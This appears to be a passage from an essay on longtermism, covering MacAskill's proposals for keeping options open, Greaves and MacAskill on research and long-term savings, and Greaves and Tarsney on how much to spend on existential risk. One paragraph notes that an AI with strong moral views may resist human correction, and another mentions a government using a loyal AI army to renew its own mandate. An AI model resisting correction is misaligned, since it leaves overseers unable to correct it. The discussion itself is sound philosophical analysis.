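It is still odd that such an opportunity should exist now. Friederich points out that a hunter-gatherer or a medieval peasant could hardly have done anything that would predictably help people thousands of years later. Longtermists reply that humanity has only recently acquired weapons that could destroy it, and may soon be able to make values permanent. This is reasonable, but it is a stronger argument for preventing disasters than for promoting any particular constitution or moral code. Advocates of a particular system have more reason to suspect they prefer it because it is familiar.

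### Keeping options open

People who can't tell which lasting state is best might try to stop the world from settling into one too soon. In *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay for Forethought, MacAskill separates proposals that keep options open from those that steer towards a better outcome. He warns that many of his ideas may prove misguided or even harmful.

One proposal is to delay claims on resources in space. A ban on such claims could take effect only once AI had started to improve itself very rapidly or the space economy had grown to 1% of the size of the Earth's. New laws and treaties could also require international agreement before any travel beyond the Solar System. MacAskill thinks such a clause might meet little resistance today, because governments regard rapid expansion into space as extremely unlikely in the next few decades. Governments may start to take it seriously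 only a few years before it begins, so rules that experts have already discussed could become the default.

Another proposal is to give important new laws and institutions an expiry date. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements, which made other countries more willing to join the United States in the project. Its members started negotiating permanent agreements after five years, and these took effect four years later. MacAskill thinks expiry dates would suit decisions that nobody yet knows how to make well, such as what rights to give AI systems.

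Slowing the development of superintelligence would delay many such decisions at once. The United States and China might each fear that the other would race ahead. But if they can see what the other is doing, each could limit how many power stations it builds as long as the other does too.

Steering the future requires more confidence about where it should go. For example, MacAskill wants developers to give AI systems good values as well as make them accept human correction, so that the future might still go fairly well if people lost control. But these aims can conflict, since an AI with strong moral views may resist correction. He would prefer AI systems that are unsure what is right and want to find out, because an AI that reasons well about morality could correct its early mistakes.

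Waiting helps only if the people who eventually decide will choose better than people would today. Suppose people choosing between two lasting states would pick the better one 60% of the time today and 80% of the time after decades of study. If someone might seize power in the meantime and impose the worse state, waiting is better only if the chance of this is below 25%. If study would raise the success rate only to 65%, the chance must be below about 8%.

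Somebody also has to enforce the delay. One country with fast enough spacecraft could defeat a ban on claiming the stars, so the ban needs an authority that can stop every such country. That authority would have much of the power that makes lock-in possible. An expiry date gives limited protection, because a government with a loyal AI army could renew its own mandate. MacAskill recognises a similar danger in plans to slow AI by giving one country or project a commanding lead. He therefore favours a lead that several companies within a country share, a coalition of democracies, or a fully global project.

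This problem is more serious the longer the delay must last. An arrangement with a 1% chance of failing each year has a 61% chance of lasting 50 years, but almost no chance of lasting a thousand. Existing institutions are therefore durable enough to postpone a decision for a few decades. Guaranteeing that nobody ever locks in their values would require an institution about as durable as the ones it was meant to prevent. Such a guarantee would itself be a form of lock-in, though it could leave most other questions open.

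### Research and savings

Donors can also fund research before choosing a project. Greaves and MacAskill argue that even if no known project beats bednets, research might find one that does. To reject this, someone would have to be almost certain that no such project exists or will appear later. But research helps only if people act well on the results, and it can create new dangers.

A government or a group of donors could also invest money and spend it when a good enough opportunity arises. In 1790 Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, with three-quarters to be paid out after 100 years and the rest after 200. By 1990 Boston's fund had grown to almost $5 million and Philadelphia's to $2.3 million. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that 2% is a cautiously high estimate of the yearly chance that such a fund fails. They note that at that rate, Texas's Permanent School Fund,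 founded in 1854, would have had about a one-in-thirty chance of surviving until now. But examples like this may mislead, because long-lived funds are easy to find and many that failed may have left little trace.

Money invested at a 5% return with a 2% yearly chance of total loss would grow about 17-fold in expectation over a century. It would have an 87% chance of being lost entirely and a 13% chance of growing more than 130-fold. Over ten years, it would grow by only a third in expectation. If advanced AI might settle the most important questions within a decade, donors who see a good opportunity now have little to gain by waiting.

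### How many opportunities, and how fast they run out

Even if the standard argument for longtermism is right, it may apply to very few projects. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, say that it directly supports only a minimal view, on which philanthropists, some policymakers and talented people choosing careers should put much more effort into reducing existential risks from technology. On the expansive view, there are many different ways to greatly improve the far future, and far-future effects decide what is best in nearly every choice anyone makes. The expansive view also holds that this would remain true even if the world already devoted more than half its output to the far future.

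Greaves and Tarsney think most of the strong opportunities lie in reducing risk, including through indirect measures such as better forecasting and preventing wars between great powers. Beyond risk reduction, they think the most promising candidates are long-term saving and settling space earlier, since the expansion of the universe puts more galaxies out of reach every year. They are much less sure about improving values and institutions. Huge numbers of people have tried to change these in competing directions for thousands of years, and no obvious mechanism would make an improvement last. Institutions run by AI might provide one, but they could equally preserve bad values.

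It is also unclear how many everyday decisions the argument covers. Someone who eats a cheaper breakfast has slightly more money to give to pandemic prevention, and almost any choice might slightly affect economic growth, education or politics. These small effects could matter more than the taste of the breakfast if reducing existential risk is a trillion times as valuable as the best near-term spending, but they probably don't if it is only ten or a hundred times as valuable.

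The same ratio determines how much the world should spend. Greaves and Tarsney assume logarithmic returns to spending, so each doubling brings the same additional benefit. The value of an extra dollar is then inversely proportional to total spending. They take current spending on existential risk to be about $1 billion a year, or 0.001% of world output, and compare an extra dollar of it with a dollar given to someone living on $500 a year. The table extends their calculation to two intermediate ratios.

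| Value of an extra dollar on existential risk, compared with giving it to the very poor | Best share of world output to spend on existential risk |
| --- | --- |
| 10 times | 0.25% |
| 100 times | 2.4% |
| 1,000 times | 20% |
| 10,000 times | 71% |

If spending on existential risk now does ten times as much good per dollar as giving to the very poor, that advantage would disappear once the spending had risen tenfold, to about $10 billion a year. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the best policy would leave about $3,600 a year per person for everything else. Under the restricted population estimate, AI safety spending does 4,000 times as much good per dollar as bednets. If bednets and cash for the poor were equally good, that ratio would imply spending half of world output on existential risk.

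These shares depend on a simple model with little evidence behind it, and the best safety projects might run out much sooner. Greaves and Tarsney also doubt that the best policy would leave people with only bare necessities, because a society that demanded so much would probably face exhaustion, resentment and conflict. Once the world had funded the most direct safety work, the best remaining ways to reduce risk might be good government, education and prosperity, which people already want for other reasons.
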